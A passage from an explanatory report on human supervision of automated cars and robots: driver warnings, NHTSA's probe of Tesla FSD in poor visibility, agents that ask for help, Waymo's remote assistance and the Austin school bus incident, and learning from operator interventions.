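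The displays also had drawbacks. In Helldin's study, drivers who saw the display spent more time looking away from the road. Kunze's drivers reported a higher workload and did worse at their other task, presumably because they had one more thing to look at. Whether looking away from the road is a drawback depends on the car. Level 3 automation lets drivers look away until they are alerted to take over, so a display that allows them to relax safely is working as intended. With a Level 2 system, drivers who look away are relying on the display for part of the monitoring. If it misses something, they are less prepared to respond than they would have been without it.

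These driving studies simulated both the automation and its uncertainty, so they did not test whether a real driving system can produce a trustworthy confidence signal. They showed that drivers can use good information about a car's limits, which a useful warning requires, but they provide little evidence about whether the car will have that information on a foggy road.

Feng describes work from 2025 and 2026 in which assistants built on language models talk to the driver. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, a test-track study by Cockram and colleagues, conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. *Driver Assistant* is a system that tries to persuade drivers to adjust their non-driving activities. Feng notes that whether such conversation leads to better takeovers is still unresolved.

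However, an earlier study of takeover messages found that people can rate the information more highly without becoming more aware of the situation. Conversation can also make a driver's behavior harder to interpret. If a car asks its driver to look at the roadworks ahead, and the driver glances up and answers "I'm ready", the glance may show understanding or just politeness. The car also travels 133 meters during a four-second exchange at 120 km/h. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if the answer will improve the driving decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes.

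### The investigation of Tesla's warnings

All of these designs assume that the car can detect when it is in difficulty. US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's cars can. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and navigates on motorways and city streets. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

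The regulator, NHTSA, opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closes the first phase, NHTSA concludes that in the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". The conditions included glare, dust and fog. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

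An alert one second before impact would be almost useless, because drivers in the meta-analysis took an average of 2.72 seconds just to begin responding. Most of those drivers were in simulators, expecting something to happen.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. "Affected" need not mean prevented, and the analysis implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA extends its concern to the updated version in a second summary, which has the same title and opens the current phase. As of March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

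The current phase is an engineering analysis that covers about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six incidents for study. According to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), the analysis could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall.

Nine crashes cannot show how often the warnings fail, because an investigation of crashes leaves out every driver who was warned in time and took over. NHTSA also suspects that some crashes of this kind were not reported. Tesla told the agency that limitations in the company's data and labeling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

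In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on July 2, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognize each kind of poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. Experiments rarely measure how long a car takes to recognize a problem and warn the driver, because the experimenter triggers the warning. NHTSA also asks for the number of correct detections, misses and false detections for two versions of the "vision failsafe", and the size of the datasets used to train them. The part of the car that judges whether the cameras can see is therefore also a learned classifier, and some conditions may be unfamiliar to it too. It is unclear from the letter whether Tesla trained the driving policy by RL.

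In its letter, NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had reduced FSD's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asks Tesla how well customers' expectations of FSD in poor visibility match what the system can do. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

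Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, objected in a message to Tesla the year before to a feature that could encourage drowsy drivers to switch on FSD. She pointed out that Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times and warned that the feature could promote overreliance.

Tesla's position has some support, because the driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to watch the road and can usually see fog. But low sun, for example, can blind a camera while the driver, behind a visor, sees well enough and has no reason to suspect a problem. In fog, where the driver sees badly too, a car that keeps its speed may seem able to see further than the driver can.

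Musk has also defended dropping radar. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek's editor argues that suitable radars were available. NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers that the document contains Tesla's own evidence that cameras alone miss hazards, but its contents are not public and the title is weak evidence.

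Better sensors and better warnings are different remedies. Radar might have detected a vehicle that the cameras lost in the glare. Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare. If that is right, it reduces the need for glare warnings. Fog and dust would still hide the road from a camera, and the car would still have to detect when that happened.

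On August 5, Tesla asked for more time to answer eight of the letter's 24 requests, including those about the individual crashes, the alerts that drivers see and the "Radar Saves Us" document. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight from August 12 to September 23.

### Missed warnings and false ones

Making a detector less sensitive reduces false warnings but increases missed ones. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA also requests details of every update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and asks whether any of them changed the rate of misses. Ford faced a similar choice with BlueCruise when it limited how a car travelling at high speed responds to stationary vehicles.

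Drivers who get false warnings respond more slowly to the next one or ignore it. After misses, they stop taking silence as a sign that all is well and check for themselves. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) compared the two errors by having 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. Misses seemed to affect only how far the students relied on the aid's silence. False alarms reduced both that reliance and the students' response to alarms, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did.

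This result seems to favor a quieter detector, but it depends on people finding out about the misses, and drivers usually don't. Suppose glare stops a car's cameras from seeing the road on 10 of every 1,000 trips, and the detector misses two of those 10. If a stopped vehicle is in the way on one such trip in 100, a missed warning will matter once in 50,000 trips, or once in 68 years at two trips a day. The other times, the car drives through the glare without incident, and the driver has one more reason to believe the car can handle it. If the detector also gives a false warning on 2% of clear trips, the driver will get one about every 25 days.

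Drivers therefore learn about false warnings from experience but hardly ever learn about missed ones, so their trust that the car will warn them can keep growing until it fails to. Complaints to the manufacturer will also be mostly about false warnings, because drivers rarely know when they should have been warned. A manufacturer with millions of cars could find the misses by looking for trips on which the cameras could not see and no alert followed, but only if it labels its data well enough to recognize them.

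A developer can avoid part of this choice by varying the strength of the alert, with a quiet signal when the system is unsure and a loud one when the driver must act. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. If most of these alerts needed no response, the softer version might have kept drivers responsive to the urgent ones. But in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to warnings they could only see than to warnings they could hear or feel, and a driver who is looking at the road may not notice a yellow message on a screen. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether it studied how the change affects drivers' ability to recognize that they need to intervene, and this request was not among the eight for which Tesla asked for more time.

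## When the agent asks a human for help

Some autonomous agents work unsupervised until they ask for help. Each agent estimates its own competence and contacts a person when the estimate is low. One person can then support many agents, because those that are working well need no attention.

The drawback is that the operator no longer decides when to intervene, and so cannot catch a failure that the agent did not foresee. Take the warehouse robot again, which meets a wet floor on 50 of every 1,000 trips and drops 15% of its loads there. Suppose it asks the operator to take over on 80% of those trips, and the operator drops 2% of loads. The expected number of loads dropped on wet floors is then

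$$40 \times 0.02 + 10 \times 0.15 = 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3$$

The total would be 7.5 if the robot never asked. Most of the remaining drops come from the ten trips on which the robot should have asked and didn't, which a more skilful operator could not prevent. But if the operator dropped 10% of loads, perhaps because requests arrived while they were busy with another robot, the total would rise to 5.5 and most of the drops would be the operator's. The arrangement needs both an agent that recognizes its limits and a person who responds correctly, because neither can compensate for the other.

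### Learning how much autonomy a person will allow

An agent can use people's past responses to learn when to ask for help. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. It chooses with a planner, which searches a model of the world for the most efficient way to reach a goal, rather than with a policy trained by RL.

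| Level | What happens | What the system learns from the person |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | A person performs the action | Nothing |
| Verified | The system proposes the action and waits | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | The system acts while a person watches | Whether the person overrides it |
| Unsupervised | The system acts alone | Nothing |

The system estimates how likely each response is and adds the expected cost of the person's help to the cost of the task. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a closed door. Having a person open it takes five minutes of their time, and asking for permission takes one. If the person approves with probability *a*, and opens the door themselves whenever they refuse, the average cost of asking is

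$$1 + 5(1 - a)$$

The robot should ask when *a* is 0.9, because asking takes 1.5 minutes, but it should call the person straight away when *a* is 0.1, because asking then takes 5.5 minutes.

The designers set which levels of autonomy the system may use at the start, and Basich and colleagues advise them to be strictest where a failure would do the most harm. The system must get a person's permission before trying a level that is not yet allowed, which the researchers call gated exploration. Without this rule, the system might try to cross a busy road alone and learn only from an accident that it can't.

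Basich and colleagues prove that such a system eventually settles on the best level for every action in every situation. They call this level the system's competence, χ, and define it as the level *l* with the lowest expected cost *q*, given the true probabilities λᴴ of the person's responses:

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q(s, a, l;\, \lambda^{H})$$

The proof requires several assumptions:

- The person is consistent, and nearly always gives the same answer to the same question.
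- The probabilities of the person's responses do not change over time.
- The system never stops encountering any combination of situation and action.
- Its estimates of the person's responses converge.
- It can get from its starting level to the best one through levels that the person allows.

These conditions are hard to meet. People change their answers as they get to know a machine, though Basich and colleagues expect the answers to settle down if the machine's abilities stay the same. The system may also be unable to detect what the person is responding to. In their example, a robot can push doors open but not pull them open, and it cannot tell the two kinds apart. If a person correctly approves only the push doors, their answers will look random to the robot. The system still converges in this case, but possibly to a low level of autonomy. The theorem guarantees convergence only "eventually"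 and doesn't specify how many requests a person will have to answer first.

This definition of competence also differs from the usual one, which is how likely the agent is to do the task acceptably. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that theirs describes the person and the machine together, and that the system can only be as competent as the person believes it to be. They mention a person who underestimates the machine. Overestimating it is more dangerous, because a person who wrongly approves an action teaches the system that it may take that action alone. Once it does, it gets no more feedback that could correct the mistake.

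In simulation, a delivery robot had to cross roads and pass through colored doors, and the meaning of the colors varied between buildings. On a single repeated route, the robot asked for approval for 46% of its actions in the first run. By the 150th run, it asked for no approvals, did 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. It had received about 275 human responses by the time it was using the best level of autonomy in nearly every situation it could still reach. With a new route each time, it took about 450 runs and 375 responses to do this across the whole campus. A simulated car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle reached the best level in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 responses.

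These requests are few, and the machine needed the help anyway. However, the car's remaining 10% matter more than their share suggests, because they are situations the car rarely or never met, where it is most likely to need to ask for help.

### Asking when a situation is new or success is unlikely

A person's past answers are of little use in a situation that nobody has ruled on. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot measure how unfamiliar its situation is and how likely it is to fail. Its policy is a neural network that learned by imitating a person's demonstrations, again not by RL. The robot hands control to a person when either of two scores exceeds its threshold:

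$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s,a) > \beta$$

For novelty, the developers train an ensemble of policies and measure how much their proposed actions vary. For risk, another network learns a function *Q* that estimates the robot's prospects of reaching its goal:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a)$$

The risk score covers dangers in familiar situations. For example, the robot has often seen a ring threaded over a peg, but the ring can still jam. The novelty score covers situations unlike the training data, where the risk network is as unreliable as the policy.

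The risk score runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the probability of failure, because *Q* discounts success further in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that is certain to finish in 100 steps has a *Q* of about 0.37 and therefore a risk score of about 0.63. Hoque and colleagues note that the score only has to separate risky situations from others. Even so, a safe robot at the start of a long task can score as riskier than a struggling one near the end.

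The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's own and its risk is below the median for the situations the robot has visited. This risk threshold is stricter than β so that control does not pass back and forth every few seconds.

The thresholds depend on the person's availability. The user states the share of time steps on which the robot may ask for help, and the software sets δ and β so that this share of the situations visited so far exceeds each one. With the share set to 1%, the robot switched to the person for novelty on 1.15% of steps and for risk on 0.79%, so the two rules together caused switches on nearly twice the stated share.

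A budget for help requests makes it easier to plan how many robots one person can serve, but it doesn't depend on how bad a failure would be. A robot carrying glassware would ask for help as often as one carrying towels, although the operator should take over from the robot with the glassware at a much lower risk of failure. If the robots moved to a more dangerous building and the software recalculated their thresholds for asking there, they would still ask at about the same rate, so they would attempt more of the dangerous situations alone.

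In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues compared several ways of triggering help, both while the robot was learning and afterwards:

| What triggers help | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (demonstrations only) | 24 of 100 | |
| Predicted disagreement with the person (SafeDAgger) | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
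| The same, with longer interventions (LazyDAgger) | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| The person's own judgement (HG-DAgger) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The robot that used both scores did as well with help as one under constant watch, which is the result that matters for supervision. Twenty successes out of 20 are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The person also made about a fifth of the moves in those runs, so the perfect score reflects the joint performance of robot and person. The robots in each row of the table had slightly different policies because they had learned from the help they received, so the table does not isolate the effect of the rule for asking. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, the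 method succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and in all 15 with help.

Hoque and colleagues then gave ten people three simulated robots each. When the robots decided when to ask for help, participants played a memory card game between requests. When participants decided when to intervene, they watched all three robots and had no game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 under constant watching, and needed fewer interventions (7.9 against 10.6). Participants also found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 under the next best method. The robots therefore completed more tasks without constant watching, provided that they asked for help at the right moments.

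Asking for help was safer in this experiment than it would be on a road, for two reasons. A robot arm can wait its turn without harming anyone, and these robots did spend time idle. The person also took full control and could see the result of every move, whereas someone who only answers a question has to trust the machine to use the answer sensibly.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxi and truck companies already depend on their vehicles requesting human help on public roads. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about this to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office reported the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). It is unclear from the replies whether any of the driving software was trained with RL.

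All seven companies say that the software does the driving and that people normally only advise it. May Mobility's vehicles can propose a maneuver outside their approved behavior for a person to approve. This resembles the verified level of a competence-aware system. Motional's cars usually stop, or slow to a crawl, before asking for help. Aurora (2026) says that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck carries out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

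*Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance at Waymo, which runs the largest of these services. The driving software sends a specific question to a remote assistant, whom Waymo calls an agent, and can use or reject the reply. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for a question from another car. Assistants do not watch a car or a group of cars. Their tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo's letter to the senator adds that the software may ask "even if the [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", and that it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

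A separate team in the United States deals with crashes, the police and towing. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. Nobody could have helped the car avoid the child, and Waymo says it does not design its help requests for that purpose.

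In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of them worked in the Philippines. Waymo says nobody oversees a car that has not asked for help, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the assistants as "overseeing" the cars. The ratio is out of date, because Waymo's recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

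The senator's staff also collected figures for the delay in sending information between a vehicle and its assistants:

| Company | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 (US centers) and 250 (abroad), both medians |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from the car to the assistant, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

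The report treats the spread of these figures as a serious risk and cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When the assistant only gives advice, transmission is the smaller part of the wait. A car at 35 mph covers about 4 meters in 250 milliseconds but 78 meters in five seconds, and Waymo says that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The transmission delay matters less than whether the scene changes while the assistant is reading it and whether the car can wait safely in the meantime.

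Delay matters far more to Tesla, the only one of the seven to tell the senator that its staff may drive a car remotely. They may do so only after every other kind of help has failed. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. At 10 mph, the car moves 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds, so a delayed picture could still endanger a nearby pedestrian. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

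None of the companies would say how often their vehicles get help, and several called the figure a trade secret. Waymo also argued that the number of requests reveals little about how well its software drives, since most requests resolve themselves. That argument has some merit, because a car may ask often out of caution or never ask because it fails to notice its limits. But Markey had also asked what share of requests led to a human input that changed the vehicle's plan, and the answer would show how much the driving depends on people. The companies could also publish how often their assistants answer wrongly. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to 6%, though this doesn't show that the total fell.

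Waymo's staffing does put a ceiling on the amount of help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly trips, that is

$$\frac{11{,}760 \times 3{,}600}{400{,}000} \approx 106 \text{ seconds per trip}$$

The true figure must be lower, since assistants also wait between requests and deal with crashes. People are therefore not secretly driving the cars. But the upper limit would still allow several short questions on every trip, and one wrong answer can cause a violation.

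### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The weather was clear, and the street was undivided with a 35 mph limit. The bus had stopped in the right westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop for these signals.

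1. The Waymo car, empty and heading east in the left lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

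Nobody was hurt. As far as the account shows, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so the car did no worse than the people around it, and it had done better until it received the answer.

The car had more useful information than the assistant in one respect, because it had been at the scene from the start, while the assistant joined partway through and had not seen the bus pull up. The car had already stopped, and its question named the two facts that mattered. The published account does not give the probability its software assigned to the signals being active. Investigators have not said which images the assistant saw, how clear they were or how long the assistant looked at them. Waymo measures its assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to be quick, but nothing published shows that haste was a factor here. The assistant may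 also have seen other vehicles driving past and taken this as a sign that the bus was not loading.

The wording made a wrong answer easier to give and harder to detect. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was one with its signals off, or that the assistant could not see any signals. The car needed to distinguish these meanings, since the last is a reason to keep waiting. The question also didn't state what the car would do next. Someone who knows that "No" will send a car past a bus full of children may look again before answering. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible reply, would have removed the ambiguity but taken a few more seconds to answer. The NTSB does not say whether the assistant could reply "can't tell".

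Markey asks in his report whether a slow connection was to blame, or whether the assistant lacked a US driver's license. A slow connection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo's typical delay to its US centers is 150 milliseconds and the car had stopped for the bus before four other vehicles went past it. The assistant may still have seen a frozen or badly outdated image. The NTSB does not mention the assistant's license, but the assistant was in Michigan, so the incident is not evidence about Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

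The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause of this and similar incidents in Austin. It published its account on March 3 as preliminary and subject to change. The account still carried that notice in September 2026, and there is no sign of a final report since. The order of events suggests that the car would have stayed where it was if the assistant had answered "Yes", but only Waymo's records can show how its software used the reply. Cars can also pass buses without any human error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier fault, which Waymo had fixed by November 17, 2025, in which stopped cars drove on because the software classed them as being in the bus's way. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is now examining why most of the school bus incidents happened after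 that fix.

### Whether a car can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would ignore guidance "that conflicts with reality". Markey's report says the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances. Waymo wrote that its software can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths, which is more cautious than the report's summary.

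The assurance is believable for advice that the car can check against what it detects for itself. In one example from Waymo's letter, an assistant proposed a route, and the car waited because it detected a cyclist about to cross its path.

Advice about what a scene means is harder to check, and an agent that asks because it is unsure has the least basis for overruling the reply. The road past the Austin bus was clear enough for six vehicles to use it, so a test for obstacles would have found no problem. Passing was wrong because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which is what the car had asked about.

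It could still give its own estimate some weight. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after the assistant says "No" is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

A 16% chance of driving past children as they board is far too high when the car could wait for the bus to leave. If the car had started at 50%, the chance would be 2%. A car that combines its own estimate with the human's reply in this way can reject a wrong answer even on a question it could not settle alone, but only if its estimate is well calibrated and its designers have penalized a mistaken "go" much more heavily than a mistaken "wait". A car that replaces its estimate with the reply will act on the wrong answer. It is not known which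 method Waymo's software used.

Learning from the human's reply could make matters worse, because a competence-aware system would count a wrong approval like any other. If wrong approvals were common, it would learn to expect approval for passing buses like this one. The proof that the system converges assumes that people answer consistently, but doesn't require their answers to be correct.

A company could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that releases a car from a stop. If each assistant independently made mistakes 2% of the time, the 16% in the example would fall to about 0.4%. But both would see the same camera images and read the same question, so whatever misled the first could easily mislead the second.

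## Deciding when to retrain and what operators learn from an update

A remote assistant can correct a single car at a bus stop, but if a company's cars keep making the same mistake, the company needs to fix it across the fleet. The company can keep the agent out of conditions it handles badly, have people supervise it more closely in those conditions, or change its policy, usually by retraining it on new data.

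### Restrict, supervise or retrain

The warehouse robot drops 15% of its loads on wet floors, which it meets on 50 of every 1,000 trips. Suppose that waiting for a floor to dry costs $5 in delay, and that retraining would lower the robot's failure rate on wet floors to 2%, the same as the operator's. The table shows the expected cost of those 50 trips, leaving out the cost of the retraining itself:

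| Remedy | Loads worth $100 | Glassware worth $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $750 | $7,500 |
| Restrict: wait until the floor is dry | $263 | $380 |
| Supervise: take over on wet floors | $150 | $1,050 |
| Retrain | $100 | $1,000 |

Taking over is better than waiting when the load is ordinary, but waiting is much better when the load is glassware, because the operator drops 2% of loads and the robot drops only about 0.26% on a dry floor. Restriction is therefore better when failures are severe, provided that someone can tell before the trip that the floor is wet.

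Retraining has a fixed cost, so it pays off when many trips benefit. If retraining costs $5,000, including tests, and saves $50 per 1,000 trips compared with having an operator take over on ordinary loads, it breaks even after 100,000 trips. A single robot making 100 trips a day would take nearly three years to make that many, but 50 robots with the same policy would take 20 days.

The failures must also have a cause that training can change. The robot may drop loads on wet floors because it has rarely practised there, because its camera cannot distinguish water from polish, or because its wheels slip. New data would make up for the lack of practice but would not improve the camera or the wheels. Operators can test this by having a person drive the robot through the same camera. If the person does much better, the hardware is adequate and the policy is probably the cause.

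Supervision suits weaknesses that people can anticipate and handle better than the agent can. Restriction and supervision are also useful while developers work on a new policy, since retraining takes time and may not succeed.

### Finding the conditions that need training

An overall success rate doesn't show what the agent should practise. The IxDRL toolkit can help by sorting an agent's runs into groups with similar scores for confidence, riskiness and so on. For the video game Breakout, Sequeira and Gervasio averaged each score over a stretch of play and grouped the stretches whose averages were close together. The two largest groups separated poor starts from good ones. The other three were more specific:

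- In 70 stretches, the agent used one identical strategy. It broke through both sides of the wall and let the ball bounce along the top, for 359 points each time.
- Another 190 came late in the game, when the agent could not hit the last few bricks before running out of lives. They averaged 29 points.
- The remaining 63 all followed the same pattern, with the agent losing a life when the ball came off the right side near the bottom.

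A developer could respond by starting practice games with only a few bricks left, or by replaying the shot the agent always misses. The number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. A standard statistical criterion favored 14, but Sequeira and Gervasio chose five to better balance the number of groups against their size. Averaging the scores over a whole stretch can also hide a brief danger.

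In the StarCraft II task, the agent commanded a small force and had to destroy an enemy building, which it did in 36% of 1,000 games. The grouping by Sequeira and colleagues revealed a weakness that this figure does not show. The agent generally used captured aircraft to destroy the building, but it mostly let captured siege tanks wander around. Its average confidence was between −0.25 and −0.37 in the three groups with tanks, and 0.36 and 0.72 in the two groups with aircraft. The obvious remedy is more practice with tanks.

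To find out which parts of the game affected the scores, the researchers trained a second model to predict each score from 529 features, such as the distance to the enemy and the health of each force. They applied SHAP, a method that calculates how much each feature contributed to the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. If the average confidence is 0.5 and the model predicts −0.2 for a particular moment, SHAP divides the drop of 0.7 among the features.

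In one game, the agent's confidence in using its aircraft fell suddenly. The SHAP values and a replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the building to help ground troops in a fight. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that someone could guide the agent to keep its ground troops out of fights when it has aircraft, or change the reward and retrain it to do so.

Neither paper reports a test of these remedies, so their effect on the success rate is unknown. SHAP explains the second model's predictions, and a feature that helps predict low confidence may not cause the agent to fail. Two of the five kinds of score were also too hard to predict for the analysis to be useful. The researchers did not test the toolkit with operators, who might struggle to turn a chart of 529 features into a request for retraining.

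### Why intervention counts mislead

A log of when operators stepped in is an imperfect guide to where a policy is weak, because it also depends on how much they trust the policy. For example, two people might each supervise the same warehouse robot for 1,000 trips, 50 of them wet. One trusts it too much and takes over on only five of the wet trips, while the other trusts it too little and takes over on all 50 wet trips and 150 dry ones.

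| | Trusts too much | Trusts too little |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 5 | 200 |
| Drops by the robot that the takeovers prevented | 0.75 | 7.9 |
| Loads the robot dropped | 9.25 | 2.1 |

The second operator's log contains 40 times as many takeovers for the same policy, and about 96% of them prevented nothing. It also makes dry floors look like a bigger problem than wet ones. The first operator's log makes wet floors look almost harmless unless someone also counts the dropped loads, and near misses may leave no record.

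If takeovers fall after an update, the policy may have improved, or operators may trust it more. A company can separate the two explanations by reviewing recordings of randomly chosen trips, including trips without a takeover. Where failures would do little harm, it can also choose some trips at random and tell operators not to intervene.

### Learning from interventions

Interventions become more valuable when the operator's actions serve as training data. A policy that learns by copying demonstrations sees only the situations the demonstrator got into. A small mistake then takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes larger ones. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this in a loop:

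1. The current policy controls the machine.
2. An expert supplies the correct action for the situations the policy reaches.
3. The developers add these examples to the earlier data and retrain the policy.
4. The new policy takes control, and the process repeats.

In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a 2019 variant by Kelly and colleagues, a person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit, and the policy learns from what the person does while in control. In ThriftyDAgger, another variant, the robot decides when to ask for help.

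Sirius, by Liu and colleagues (2023), also learns from the steps on which nobody intervened, but gives them less weight. It draws half of its training examples from interventions and up to half from the original demonstrations, and fills any remainder with steps the policy controlled itself. If 500 of 10,000 recorded steps are interventions, training uses each of them ten times as often as it would if it sampled all steps equally.

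These methods differ in how much harm an operator's bad judgement can do. If the operator misses a failure, HG-DAgger misses a correction it could have learned from, but a method that copies every recorded step learns to repeat the failure. RLIF, an RL method, penalizes the agent when an intervention starts, so the operator's corrections need not be close to ideal, as Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *UniIntervene++*. But an operator who steps in needlessly would still penalize sound behavior.

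In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on household tasks. Their policies were neural networks trained by imitation, not RL. The operator held a pair of mechanical arms that moved with the robot's own, and touching a grip transferred control of the whole robot. After every 25 attempts, the researchers retrained the policy on all the demonstrations and corrections so far.

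After four rounds, the policies' average success rate without help across eight tasks had risen from 25.6% to 93.9%. Policies trained on 100 extra demonstrations instead of 100 corrected attempts reached only 58.3%. On one task, taking a radio from a fridge, success fell from 39.6% to 30.4% after training on the extra demonstrations. Corrections probably helped more because they covered situations where the policy was failing, whereas many of the demonstrations repeated what it could already do.

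On two simulated tasks, the researchers also varied how the policy used the recordings. A person decided when to intervene, and a program generated the corrective movements. The table shows success rates without help after four rounds:

| Training data | Radio from the fridge | Moving strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 39.6% | 53.2% |
| Everything recorded, equally weighted | 88.0% | 10.8% |
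| Everything recorded, weighted as in Sirius | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| Demonstrations and corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 90.0% | 92.8% |

Copying everything worked well on one task but made the policy far worse on the other, where it probably learned its own mistakes. More data did not always help. On the strawberry task, the Sirius version fell from 78.8% after the second round to 37.6% after the third, then returned to 78.8% after the fourth. A developer who released every update without testing it would have released the worse third-round version.

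Corrections also became rarer, and the time a person spent in control per attempt fell by 72% over the four rounds. The operators' total work may have fallen by less, because they still had to watch every attempt and Ai and colleagues measured only the time in control.

In a smaller study, three operators with different amounts of experience each completed three rounds of corrections while a robot hung a mug on a rack. In the first round, one operator was in control for 34.6% of the time and the other two for about 16% each. The operators may have had different standards for stepping in, or one may have made corrections more slowly. Over all three rounds, the operator with the highest first-round share was in control for 19.9% of the time, and the others for 11.8% and 14.7%.

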